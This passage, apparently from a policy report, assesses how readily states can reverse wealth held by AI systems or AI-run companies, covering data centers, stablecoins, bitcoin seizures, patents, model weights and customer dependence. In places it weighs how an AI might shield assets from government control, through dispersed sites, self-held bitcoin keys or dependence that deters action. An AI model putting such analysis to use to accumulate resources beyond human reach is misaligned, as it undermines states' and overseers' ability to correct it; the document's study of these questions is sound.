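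Rented capacity is easier to replace than a company's own data center, which may require waiting years for a new building and grid connection. A company that loses one provider can go to another the same day, unless the order covers every provider or the company's bank account is frozen too.

A company that owns servers may not control them in practice. Many companies keep theirs in another firm's building, and that firm can disconnect them. An AI is better protected if its company also owns the building, but it would still depend on the utility and on people to replace failed parts.

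### Dispersal, competition and other tenants

Spreading machines across several countries would limit what any one government could take, as spreading shares does. But the United States has influence over foreign sites that use American chips. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House has added provisions to another bill in the defense package against Chinese firms' use of American chips in overseas data centers. American controls would have less effect on a site with Chinese chips, but China could then put similar pressure on it.

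Many states compete for data centers by offering tax breaks, but this competition protects a company most before it builds. Afterward, the building and its grid connection cannot move, and the host can change the terms. Raymond Vernon described this problem for foreign mines and factories in the 1970s, and economists call it the obsolescing bargain. The company could move its chips, but only to a site with enough power for them. Texas was competing hard for data centers when it paused their connections, and it had requests for 474 gigawatts, so it could risk losing some.

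Many small sites would be harder to find than a single large one. A site with 36 chips of the kind in the earlier example would draw about 46 kilowatts, roughly as much as 40 American homes. It could be enough to run an AI, on the 2024 estimate of a few dozen chips per copy, but it would not hold much wealth. Matching the chips in one 100 MW data center would take nearly 2,200 such sites, each needing premises, power and maintenance. A law-abiding company would also list its sites in leases, tax returns and insurance policies, so using small sites would slow a reversal down but not keep the machines secret.

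Damage to other tenants is a better reason for a government to hesitate. In 2011 the FBI seized servers from a hosting company in Virginia and knocked unrelated customers' websites offline. Cutting the power to a shared data center would disrupt far more tenants, possibly including hospitals or the government itself. But a cloud provider can usually close one account without affecting the others, so an AI that rents gets little protection from the presence of other tenants. An AI that runs the whole site gets more, though the state could still replace the management and keep the tenants' machines on.

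### Scoring computing hardware

| Measure | Owned data center | Rented capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Control points | Several. The utility, the network company or the owner is enough, while chip makers can mostly prevent expansion. | Several. The cloud provider, the company that rents or its bank is enough. |
| Time | Hours to cut the power once officials have authority, days to years to take title | Minutes once the provider decides to act |
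| Reach of one state | Full over sites on its territory, weaker abroad except through suppliers | Full over local providers, and often over their machines abroad |
| What the state gets | Nothing from a shutdown. From seizure, useful machines that quickly lose value, and possibly a valuable grid connection. | Nothing |
| Cost and harm to others | High if other tenants lose service, and compensation may be due for a purchase | Low for one account, high if every provider must stop serving AI-run companies |

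States can reverse an AI's hold on rented computing capacity about as easily as its hold on a bank deposit. An owned data center takes more effort because officials must deal with tenants, staff and perhaps compensation, but it cannot move and depends on a grid that the state regulates. An owned data center is also exposed to policies that have nothing to do with AI ownership. The Texas pause delayed law-abiding companies along with those that had ignored the survey, and it would also have delayed an AI-run company waiting to switch on.

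## Cryptocurrency and stablecoins

Governments can take stablecoins, the dollar-linked tokens that an AI would probably find more convenient than bitcoin for paying bills. Supporters of cryptocurrency often describe it as money that no government can take, which is partly true of bitcoin. Holding either one doesn't require a bank, and there is no building for a utility to disconnect, as there is with a data center.

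### Keys and ledgers

A cryptocurrency is essentially a public list of addresses and the coins at each one. Thousands of computers keep copies of this list, called a ledger or blockchain. An address is a string of characters, similar to an account number, and the ledger does not record who controls it.

Each address has a private key, a secret number that lets anyone who knows it spend the coins there. A bitcoin key can have up to 78 digits, so nobody can guess one that software has chosen properly. Suppose an AI wants to pay a chip-rental company 2 bitcoin from an address. Its software writes a payment instruction and uses the key to add a digital signature, which proves that the sender knows the key without revealing it. Other computers check the signature and confirm that nobody has already spent the coins. One of them adds the payment to the ledger, typically within an hour. Nobody asks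 for a name or checks whether the payer is a legal person.

The coins exist only as entries on the ledger, and a "wallet" is software or a device that stores keys. Anyone who copies a key can spend the coins as easily as the original holder, and whoever moves them first gets them. A government that finds a key will therefore usually move the coins to its own address immediately. A thief who copies a key gains practical control, but the victim may still have legal title.

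Many people leave their coins with an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency and keeps the keys for its customers. The state can freeze these coins as easily as a bank deposit, by ordering the exchange to do so. During the Canadian protests of 2022, an Ontario court also sent a freezing order to Nunchuk, which makes software for people who keep their own keys. Nunchuk replied that it could not freeze anything because it did not hold its users' keys.

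### How issuers freeze stablecoins

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Tether issues the largest, USDT, and Circle issues USDC. Both tokens are programs on existing ledgers such as Ethereum, and each program has a blocklist that the issuer can edit. Circle can block an address without the holder's key or device. As F-NEWS's *Nach dem Binance-Hack* explains, a transfer of USDC from a blocked address fails even if the holder signs it with a valid key.

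Stablecoin issuers used their power to freeze tokens after the theft of more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, which American authorities blame on North Korea. Tether froze more than $1.5 billion of USDT within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). Circle froze about $1.1 billion of USDC. *Stablecoins* (2026), an article for German investors, reports that a court filing in Abu Dhabi also listed $1.42 billion in bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it. The Abu Dhabi court ordered a worldwide freeze and sent notice to about 26,000 addresses through the blockchain. The thieves can ignore that notice, but the 18 companies named in the order, including Circle, must keep their existing blocks in place.

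Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total, including the Binance money. That figure has risen quickly from the roughly $4.2 billion that ForkLog reported earlier. The analytics firm Elliptic counted about 5,700 wallets that issuers, mainly Tether and Circle, had blocked by the end of 2025.

Most of Tether's freezes concern fraud and theft, but the company, which is based in El Salvador, also enforces American sanctions. In April 2026 it froze more than $344 million at two addresses, acting on information from American officials. The next day OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, listed the addresses as belonging to Iran's central bank. According to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, by the law firm EMM Legal, police and other agencies often ask Tether for a freeze before they start formal proceedings. The holder may therefore lose the use of the money before there is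 an official decision they can appeal.

A freeze leaves the tokens where they are, so a state that wants the money needs the issuer's help again. On November 23 the Justice Department filed a forfeiture claim to the frozen USDC. Coin Insider's *DOJ Seeks $1.1B USDC Forfeiture Linked to Binance Hack* reports that Circle had told investigators it could not move the blocked tokens but agreed to issue the same amount of new USDC to the government if a court ordered forfeiture. Tether has already returned about 1.2 billion USDT to victims and law enforcement by reissuing tokens.

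### What the GENIUS Act requires

The US *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows a company to issue a payment stablecoin in the United States only if it has the technology to comply with any "lawful order", and does comply. Such an order can require the issuer to seize, freeze or burn (destroy) tokens, or to stop their transfer. The act takes effect in January 2027 at the latest.

The order must come from a federal court or an authorized federal agency, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and be open to review or appeal. These conditions would give an AI-run company some protection, since an official could not simply order an issuer to freeze whatever AI systems hold. But they apply only to orders an issuer must obey, and do not stop it from freezing tokens voluntarily at an official's request. Circle blocked the stolen USDC voluntarily, and a court order followed on November 12.

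The act also bars exchanges and similar businesses from offering a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States unless the issuer can and will obey these orders. Congress treats licensed issuers as financial institutions, so they must identify their account holders, check sanctions lists and report suspicious payments.

The act places these duties on companies, not on the ledger itself. Its definition of a digital asset service provider excludes people who develop ledger software or validate transactions. Its limits on issuing and selling stablecoins also don't apply to direct transfers between two individuals acting for themselves. An AI is probably not an "individual", but this should matter little because the limits apply to issuers and sellers, not to someone making a payment.

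### Stablecoins compared with deposits

A stablecoin, like a bank deposit, is a claim on a company that can refuse to honor it. In one respect stablecoins are easier to freeze than deposits. Officials must contact six banks to freeze $3 million spread across them, but Tether alone can block 3 million USDT spread across six wallets. Splitting the money between USDT and USDC would add only one more firm for officials to contact.

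Officials have to know the holder's addresses. Unlike a bank, which knows its customers' names, a stablecoin issuer may know nothing about someone who received its tokens from another holder. This makes little difference for a lawful company that lists its wallets in its accounts and tax returns.

American deposit insurance does not cover stablecoin holders if an issuer fails, but the GENIUS Act requires issuers to hold a dollar of reserves for every dollar of tokens and puts holders ahead of other creditors for those reserves. This is better protection than large depositors had in Cyprus. Holders are still exposed to bank failures, because issuers may keep some of their reserves in bank accounts. USDC briefly fell below 90 cents in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed while holding $3.3 billion for USDC's issuer, Circle.

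### How governments have obtained bitcoin

Nobody can block a bitcoin address, so a government needs the key to take the coins. Governments have still obtained many. According to estimates in The Block's *UK High Court rules Chinese law governs claims over $5 billion* (2026), the United States holds about 328,000 bitcoin, China 190,000 and Britain 61,000, which together make up nearly 3 percent of all existing bitcoin.

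Court records document one of the largest recoveries. In August 2016 a hacker took about 119,750 bitcoin, then worth around $70 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. American investigators followed the coins on the public ledger for years and came to suspect Ilya Lichtenstein, an entrepreneur in New York. They obtained a warrant for his cloud storage account and found an encrypted file there. In January 2022 they decrypted the file, which listed about 2,000 addresses with their private keys, and used the keys to seize more than 94,000 bitcoin, by then worth $3.6 billion. Lichtenstein pleaded guilty in 2023 and received a five-year sentence in 2024. In January 2025 a court ordered the government to return most of the coins to Bitfinex.

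In October and November 2018, British police searched properties in London and seized devices that gave them access to the bitcoin. Zhimin Qian, who had run an investment fraud in China, later pleaded guilty to money laundering. In October 2026 the High Court ruled that Chinese law decides whether her victims own any of the coins, and lawyers for some of them plan to appeal. Eight years after the searches, the state fully controls the coins in practice, but the courts have not decided who owns them.

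### The bitcoin linked to Chen Zhi

It is much less clear how the United States obtained its largest haul. On October 14, the US Department of Justice (2025) asked a federal court in Brooklyn to order the forfeiture of about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. A few days earlier, a grand jury had charged Chen Zhi, founder of Cambodia's Prince Group (US Department of Justice, *United States of America against Chen Zhi*, 2025). Prosecutors allege that he used forced labor in guarded compounds to defraud people online, and that the bitcoin came from this business. He denies the allegations.

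On December 29, 2020, someone drained 127,272 bitcoin in about two hours from the wallets of LuBian, a bitcoin-mining operation linked to Chen. Chen and his company sent some 1,500 messages over the blockchain offering a reward for the coins' return but got no reply, according to VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin*. Hankyung's *미국은 어떻게 '범죄왕'의 비트코인 21조를 압수했나* reported that the coins barely moved until June and July 2024, when they went to wallets that the analytics firm Arkham labels as the US government's.

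The US government has not explained who took the coins in 2020 or how it got the keys. In November 2025 a Chinese government cybersecurity agency accused the United States of carrying out the hack. Others suspect that a flaw in LuBian's wallets let an outsider in, or that a well-meaning hacker handed the coins over. Elliptic concluded that it was unclear how the United States came to control the coins, or even whether they had been stolen. Hankyung notes that Chen or someone close to him might have given up the keys.

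Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China in January 2026, but the American forfeiture case continued. In March his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss it and to make the government explain how it had obtained the coins. Prosecutors replied that Chen had no standing to take part. Dozens of other parties have also claimed the bitcoin, and the victims' lawyers also want to know how the government obtained it because the information could strengthen their clients' claims, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. The court does not appear to have decided who gets the coins. At bitcoin's price in late November 2026, about $60,000, the coins were worth roughly $7.7 billion, half their value when the government announced the case.

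The Chen case is weak evidence that the United States can take any bitcoin it wants. If LuBian's keys were easy to guess, the same method may work only on badly made wallets. But the case does show how little a holder can do once someone else has used the key. Chen was rich and politically connected, yet he could only send messages and hope for an answer.

### Making coins hard to spend

A state that cannot find a key can still try to stop people from accepting the coins. Few cloud providers or electricity companies take bitcoin directly, so an AI that held it would usually have to sell some for dollars through an exchange. Exchanges check their customers much as banks do, so they might turn away an AI-run company for the same reasons a bank might.

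OFAC has put cryptocurrency addresses on its sanctions lists since 2018, and American businesses may not deal with them. The public ledger makes a listing more effective, because anyone can follow coins from a listed address to the next one and refuse them there too. An exchange outside the United States might also refuse them if it wants American customers or an American bank. An AI whose address was listed could still sign payments, but fewer and fewer people would want to receive them.

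One country can rarely make bitcoin worthless. China declared cryptocurrency trading illegal in September 2021, and bitcoin's price reached a new record that November. An AI facing a ban in one country could still spend its coins in another, if a supplier there would accept them.

### The Tornado Cash sanctions

In August 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixed users' coins, which made it hard to match deposits with withdrawals. The Treasury accused it of helping North Korean hackers launder stolen money. Unusually, much of the service consisted of programs on the Ethereum ledger that nobody, including the people who wrote them, could change or remove.

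The sanctions made the service much less useful, but its programs kept running. The website went offline, Circle froze the USDC at the listed addresses, and use fell sharply. Americans immediately lost legal access, though anyone willing to break the law could still send coins to the programs.

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favor. The sanctions law covers only "property", and the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

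The Tornado Cash ruling would do little to protect AI-held wealth. It protected programs that nobody controlled, but coins at an address plainly have an owner, or at least someone who can exclude others from using them. An AI system also differs from the Tornado Cash programs if a developer can alter it or switch it off. Since the court was interpreting a statute, Congress could change the result by giving the president power over such programs.

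### The Ethereum community's reversal of 2016

The people who run a ledger can change it. In 2016 thousands of investors put ether, Ethereum's currency, into an automated investment fund called The DAO. That June an attacker exploited a flaw in the fund's code and moved about 3.6 million ether, worth over $50 million, into an account that locked the funds for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the delay to write new software that would transfer the money to a refund program.

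Nobody could order the network to adopt the new software. The developers held an informal vote. Holders of only a small share of all ether took part, and a large majority favored the change. Most of the computers that maintained the ledger switched on July 20, and the investors got their money back. A minority refused and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the coins. The attacker therefore lost most of the value but kept some in a less popular currency.

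This was a full reversal, though no state carried it out. It shows that a key protects coins only while most of the network accepts the existing records. But a government would find it hard to do the same, because it would have to persuade or compel people in many countries. Ethereum's developers have also become less willing to intervene. They rejected calls to undo the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

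Smaller networks may be easier to influence. In May 2025 the companies and individuals who maintain the Sui ledger agreed to block about $160 million that a hacker had stolen. Sui had just over 100 maintainers at the time, so a government with influence over enough of the maintainers of a similar network might be able to obtain a freeze.

### An AI as key holder

A person can memorize a key and refuse to reveal it. A judge can jail the person for contempt but cannot extract the key from their memory. An AI has to keep its key on a machine or use a service that signs payments for it. The firm that runs the machine may be able to copy the key, and a court can order it to try. Investigators in the Bitfinex case found the keys this way, in files held by an online storage company.

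Encryption could slow a search. But officials who only want to stop the AI from using the coins can shut down its machines, which leaves it unable to sign transactions. If those machines hold the only copy of the key, the coins stay on the ledger and nobody can ever spend them. The AI would lose the coins without the state gaining any money, which a government worried about the AI might find acceptable.

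Copying an AI makes this weakness worse. If a developer runs a thousand copies of a system and each one knows the key, officials have a thousand places to look for it, and any copy could spend the coins without the others' agreement.

In practice, a human often holds the wallet of a supposedly rich AI. The best-known such AI is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey of Wellington, New Zealand, created in 2024. It posted jokes and manifestos on the social network X, and cryptocurrency traders created a token called GOAT in response. The tokens allotted to the bot were soon worth more than a million dollars, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Arkham (2024) noted that the bot needed people to set up its wallet.

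The bot's control over the money depends on Ayrey. According to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), he lets it make decisions by asking what it wants and trying to do it. CryptoRank reports that a review found him legally responsible for the bot's wallet and intellectual property. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* says existing law treated the holdings as his personal property. If Ayrey went bankrupt, his creditors might therefore be able to claim the bot's fortune.

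Ayrey has tried to move the bot's money to a separate legal body. According to dev.ua, a non-profit foundation called the Truth Collective, created in early 2025, is to manage the bot's cryptocurrency and intellectual property until AI systems can own property and pay taxes. But *An AI became a crypto millionaire* described him as still building the foundation that October, and most of these accounts seem to rely on what he has said. So it is unclear whether the foundation legally owns the coins. Even if it does, the bot owns nothing. A court could order the foundation to hand over the coins, and whoever runs it could stop following the bot's wishes.

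### Scoring stablecoins and bitcoin

The bitcoin column covers coins whose key is with the AI or its company. Bitcoin at an exchange belongs with bank deposits.

| Measure | Stablecoins | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Control points | Several. The issuer, the wallet's owner or the firm that hosts the AI is enough. | Fewer. Anyone who can copy the key or shut down the AI is enough, but no issuer or bank is involved. |
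| Time | Minutes for a freeze, months or years for a contested forfeiture | Minutes once officials have the key, but finding it may take years or prove impossible |
| Reach of one state | Full over local issuers, and very wide for the United States because foreign issuers cooperate | Full over keys, machines and exchanges on its territory, weak elsewhere |
| What the state gets | Nothing from a freeze, and replacement tokens worth a dollar each from forfeiture | The coins, at an unpredictable price, if it has the key. Nothing if it only blocks their use. |
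| Cost and harm to others | Low for one wallet, high if users lose trust in the issuer | Low for one wallet, though a long investigation is expensive |

Stablecoins are about as easy to reverse as bank deposits, and sometimes easier. Bitcoin is the hardest to seize of the holdings considered so far, but that mostly helps holders who are willing to defy a court. If a judge orders an AI-run company to transfer its bitcoin, the company can keep the coins only by breaking the law. Bitcoin still has an advantage over a bank account for a law-abiding AI, because there is no bank or issuer that can act without the holder's knowledge. Officials who do not have the key will often have to approach the company directly, and it may get to argue its case before it loses the coins.

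## Patents, copyright, trade secrets and model weights

A bitcoin key, a secret recipe and the files of a trained AI model are valuable only as long as outsiders don't have them. A patent applicant, by contrast, must publish how the invention works. In return, the state lets the patent's owner stop others from making, using or selling the invention, usually for 20 years from the application. Copyright similarly lets the owner of a book, picture or program stop others from copying it.

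States reverse different forms of intellectual property in different ways. A patent is a state's promise to stop competitors from using an invention, and the state can withdraw that promise. If a court strikes down a company's patent on a battery, the company still knows how to make the battery, but competitors can now make it too. If the company has instead kept its method secret, the state can remove that advantage only by letting competitors learn the method or by stopping the company from using it.

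### Why an AI cannot be an inventor or author

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested in several countries whether an AI can be an inventor. In 2019 he filed two US patent applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The patent office rejected them, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the rejection in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in American statutes ordinarily means a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

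Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture that another of his systems had made on its own. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the D.C. Circuit looked at the rest of the act in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, the author's widow or children can inherit certain rights, and the owner must sign any transfer. Copyright also belongs to the author from the moment of creation, which makes little sense for a machine that can't own property. The court concluded that an author must be human. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

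A law that let AI systems own property would not necessarily make them authors under copyright law. The D.C. Circuit noted that married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even when the law forbade them to own copyrights, so authorship and ownership can be separate. An AI that could own property might be able to buy a copyright from a human author but still not create one.

British patent law leads to the same result. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Thaler argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court unanimously disagreed, because an invention is not a physical thing that passes to the owner of the machine that produced it. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office does not examine applications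 as the American and British offices do.

Unlike American law, British law has since 1988 given 50 years of copyright protection to written, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. The legal author is whoever made the necessary arrangements, usually the person who typed the prompt, so the AI does not own the copyright. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes removing this protection because it found no evidence that it was still valuable. The report also describes an apparent contradiction in the law, which requires these works to be original but judges originality by an author's creative choices. A company that relies on this protection for its AI's output may therefore have weaker rights than it thinks, even before Parliament acts.

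### What a company can own

A company run by an AI can own patents and copyrights if a human created the invention or work. It can buy them, or employ people who sign their inventions over to it. American law treats an employer as the author of what its employees write at work. Thaler tried to use this rule by calling his AI an employee, but the D.C. Circuit held that the rule covers only work that a human created.

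People may use AI to help them invent or write. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the British judgment, said the outcome might have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a tool, according to NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023). In November 2025 the US patent office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions. It now applies the same test to every invention and does not accept an AI as an inventor, even a joint one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Patent and Trademark Office released Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. The test is "conception", meaning a human must have formed a definite idea of the complete invention.

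According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the copyright ruling *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the human-author requirement is likely to have little practical effect, because applicants can name the person who used the AI. That may be true of applications nobody questions, but it is less convincing when money is at stake and a competitor has reason to investigate.

Suppose an AI-run company sues a competitor for copying a drug, and the company's patent names a staff chemist as the inventor. The competitor's lawyers can demand the company's records and question the chemist under oath. If she asked the AI for a molecule that blocks a certain protein and approved the first answer, a court might find that no human had conceived the drug. Owners can usually correct a patent that names the wrong inventor, but here there would be no human inventor to name. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship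 Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) tells companies to document what their people contributed, but if a company's AI does nearly all the research, honest records would help the competitor.

The US Copyright Office can withdraw protection from AI-generated work after registering it. It registered a comic book in 2022, then withdrew protection from the images in February 2023 after learning that the artist had made them with the image generator Midjourney. She kept the copyright in her text and in the arrangement of the pages.

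Jason Allen also used Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He applied for copyright without disclosing that he had used Midjourney, but the Copyright Office already knew about the picture, as The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reported. The office refused to register it, and Allen sued. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). If Allen loses, a company that sells AI-made images might own only the changes its staff made to them.

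### How states reverse patents and copyright

Invalidating a patent is the most complete reversal, because the owner loses title, exclusivity and income together. In the United States, a competitor can ask a patent office board to cancel a patent, which usually takes about 18 months. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in 2018, reasoning that a patent is a "public franchise" that Congress may let an agency take back. Federal agencies can't file these challenges, but the head of the patent office can order a re-examination without any request. The board considers only whether earlier patents and publications show that the invention was old or obvious, so an argument that no human invented it would usually go to court.

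A compulsory licence lets someone else use a patented invention without the owner's consent. The owner keeps title but loses exclusivity and usually some income. Article 31 of the TRIPS agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, allows these licences under certain conditions. The applicant must normally have tried to get a licence from the owner on reasonable terms, though a government can waive this requirement in an emergency or for its own non-commercial use. The licence must mainly serve the home market, the owner must receive "adequate remuneration", and a court or other higher authority must be able to review the decision.

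Adequate remuneration can be far less than the owner earned before. In March 2012 India licensed Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar to Natco, an Indian manufacturer, about eight months after Natco applied. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's treatment, and Natco could charge no more than 8,880. After an appeal, Natco had to pay Bayer 7 percent of its sales, or at most about 620 rupees per patient each month. Bayer could still sell the drug, but patients had little reason to pay its price.

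A federal statute, Section 1498, lets US agencies and their contractors use any American patent or copyright without a licence, and a court can't order them to stop. The owner keeps title and can still exclude private competitors, but it can only claim "reasonable and entire compensation" from the government, and collecting it may take years. In 2001, after the anthrax mail attacks, the health secretary threatened to buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 to 95 cents a pill.

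Individual American states can sometimes avoid paying damages for infringement. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that a filmmaker could not sue North Carolina for damages under a federal copyright law after the state posted his footage of a pirate shipwreck. The court had reached a similar result for patents in 1999.

A secrecy order stops a patent from being granted. The US patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and forbid the applicant to reveal the invention. The order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely, and around 6,000 have been in force in recent years. The applicant still owns the application and can claim compensation for the resulting damage, but it has no exclusivity and can't openly sell licences. An AI-run company that invented a new method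 of encryption could face such an order even if no one objected to an AI running it.

Russia's government can authorize local firms to use a patent for defense, security or public health. In return, the firm owed the patent owner 0.5 percent of its revenue from the product. In March 2022, after Western countries imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, a decree cut this to zero for owners from states that Russia considers unfriendly. These owners keep title and can still exclude firms that lack authorization, contrary to some early reports that the decree had abolished foreign patents. In late 2023 Russia authorized local production of semaglutide, the active ingredient in Novo Nordisk's drug Ozempic. Novo Nordisk is Danish, and Denmark is on Russia's list of unfriendly states, so the decree would entitle the company to nothing for that use.

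The Russian rate depends on the owner's nationality, regardless of what the owner has done. A state could in principle set a separate rate for AI-run companies. TRIPS would make this harder to defend because it requires governments to consider each authorization on its merits. But only another government can bring a dispute at the World Trade Organization, and a dispute takes years.

States can also take ownership outright. During the First World War, the United States seized thousands of German patents and sold many to a private foundation, which licensed them to American firms.

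### One patented invention in five countries

Patents are national, so an invention protected in five countries has five patents. Suppose an AI-run company earns $10 million a year from an invention, $2 million of it in each country. One country then issues a compulsory licence at a tenth of the former rate, and sales stay the same. Income there falls to $200,000, and the total is

4 × $2 million + $0.2 million = $8.2 million

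The company loses 18 percent of its income, and would lose 20 percent at the Russian rate of zero. The other four countries don't have to follow, so cutting its whole income to a tenth would take five decisions under five sets of laws.

This protection is stronger than what a fund gets from holding shares in many countries, because no custodian holds all the patents. But one company owns them all, so its home state could act against the company, as it could against the fund, or end the company's legal status. A long freeze of the company's bank account could also make it lose the patents, because most countries cancel a patent if the owner doesn't pay the renewal fees.

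Reversing a patent also differs from reversing a bank deposit because other people gain from the reversal. A compulsory licence for a drug, for example, gives patients cheaper medicine. In the inequality *g* > *a* + *c*, the harm to others, *c*, is close to zero in the short run, and voters may reward the government. The main harm comes later, if inventors decide the country's patents aren't worth having.

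### Why secrets are hard to take and easy to ruin

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret, but not someone who discovers it independently. Model weights are the numbers a trained AI model uses to turn a question into an answer. It is unclear whether copyright covers them, because a training process sets them rather than a person. Developers therefore rely largely on secrecy.

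An AI doesn't usually hold its own weights as wealth, because its developer decides who may use them. But a company that an AI runs could own the weights of a different model, such as one that reads X-rays, and sell hospitals access to it.

If police copied the company's weights, the company would still have them and could carry on as before. Even if police took every copy, the people and AI systems that trained the model might know how to train another, and nobody can make them unlearn that. The state can, however, destroy a secret's value by making it public.

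Suppose the X-ray service has sales of $10 million a year and spends $4 million on computing. If a government published the weights, anyone with suitable machines could offer the same service, and competition might push the company's sales down toward the $4 million it spends on computing. This would happen in every country at once, because people abroad could download the weights. A single state can therefore do more damage to a secret than to a patent with the same income, and it can't undo the damage.

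The US Constitution gives trade secrets some protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government must pay for if it takes them, but that Monsanto had no claim for data it gave a regulator when the law already allowed the regulator to disclose it. A legislature could do the same by making disclosure a condition of a licence to sell AI services. An AI-run company that accepted the condition might have no right to compensation.

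A government that feared a model's capabilities would be unlikely to publish its weights and more likely to forbid their use. The owner would then keep title and the secret but could not lawfully earn income from the weights in that country. The UK government considered allowing models onto the British market only if they complied with certain British rules, an approach the EU already takes for some AI systems. It warned that such limits would be complex to enforce and could reduce the choice of AI systems in Britain.

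Copyright owners may be able to block a model too. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, an English judge accepted that a model could be an infringing copy if it contained copies of protected works. She found that Stability's model didn't contain any, and Getty has appealed. A German court found that an OpenAI model did retain song lyrics. If other courts agree, a model's owner could lose the right to offer it in a country because of how someone trained it years earlier.

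A government can later lift a ban. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, barred the company Rytr from offering an AI tool that wrote customer reviews. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, after the Trump administration told agencies to review orders that burdened AI.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC has gone further, ordering companies to delete models trained on data they should not have had. The first such order, in 2019, required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the algorithms it had derived from that data. The FTC has issued similar orders in at least three later cases.

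Everalbum ran a photo storage app and, according to the FTC, misled users about its use of face recognition. In 2021 it had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data through a children's diet app without proper parental consent. In 2022 it agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any models built with the data. Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Under a settlement announced in December 2023, it had to delete the images and any models derived from them, and could not use face recognition for surveillance for five years.

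All three companies had to confirm the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury. Rite Aid also had to tell other firms that had received the images to delete them, and ask them to confirm in writing. None of the orders appears to have required an outside expert to search the company's machines for remaining copies. The FTC can punish a false statement if it learns of one, but a copy of a model on a forgotten backup disk is hard to detect. These orders therefore constrain honest companies more than dishonest ones, as do orders to hand over bitcoin.

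In 2024 the FTC also ordered the antivirus company Avast to delete browsing data it had sold and any algorithms derived from that data. These cases are limited evidence about the danger to a law-abiding AI, because the FTC accused each company of breaking the law. They also concerned models that the companies could replace or do without. Courts and regulators may be more hesitant to order the deletion of a large general model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

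A deletion order could also cover the model that directs a company's assets. The company would keep its money and patents and might appoint a different AI to manage them.

### Scoring granted rights and secrets

| Measure | Patents and copyright | Trade secrets and model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Control points | Several. A court or patent office is enough for one country's rights, and the owning company is enough for all of them. | Several. The owner, an employee who knows the secret or a firm that stores the file is enough to disclose it. |
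| Time | No delay for US government use, months for a compulsory licence, a year or more for invalidation | Minutes to publish a file the state already has, months or years for a contested deletion order |
| Reach of one state | Full over its own patents and copyrights, none over those of other countries | Worldwide if it discloses the secret, but only its own territory if it bans use |
| What the state gets | Cheaper use of the invention or work, but little it could sell | A copy it can use itself, or nothing from a ban or deletion |
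| Cost and harm to others | Low or even negative at first, though investors may lose confidence | Low if substitutes exist, high if customers lose a service or a dangerous model becomes public |

A portfolio of patents in many countries is harder for one state to reverse than a bank deposit of the same value, if the state leaves the owning company alone. Each patent is still insecure, because a government can cut the income from it without accusing the owner of anything. A trade secret is safer than a patent as long as no official has a reason to ask for it. If a court ordered a law-abiding company to hand over the secret, the company would have to comply and would then depend on the state to keep it secret.

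## Customers and governments that depend on an AI's services

If a country's hospitals can't schedule operations without an AI-run company, that company has power over them that no bank or registry records. Dependence here means the loss that others would suffer if the service stopped. The prospect of that loss keeps customers paying and may deter a government from acting against the AI.

A state can't seize customers' dependence on an AI's services, because nobody owns it. A company that sells those services to hospitals owns its contracts with them, but the hospitals may still need the services after a contract expires, or stop needing them before then. To end the dependence, the state has to replace the services or get customers to do without them.

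### Theories of dependence

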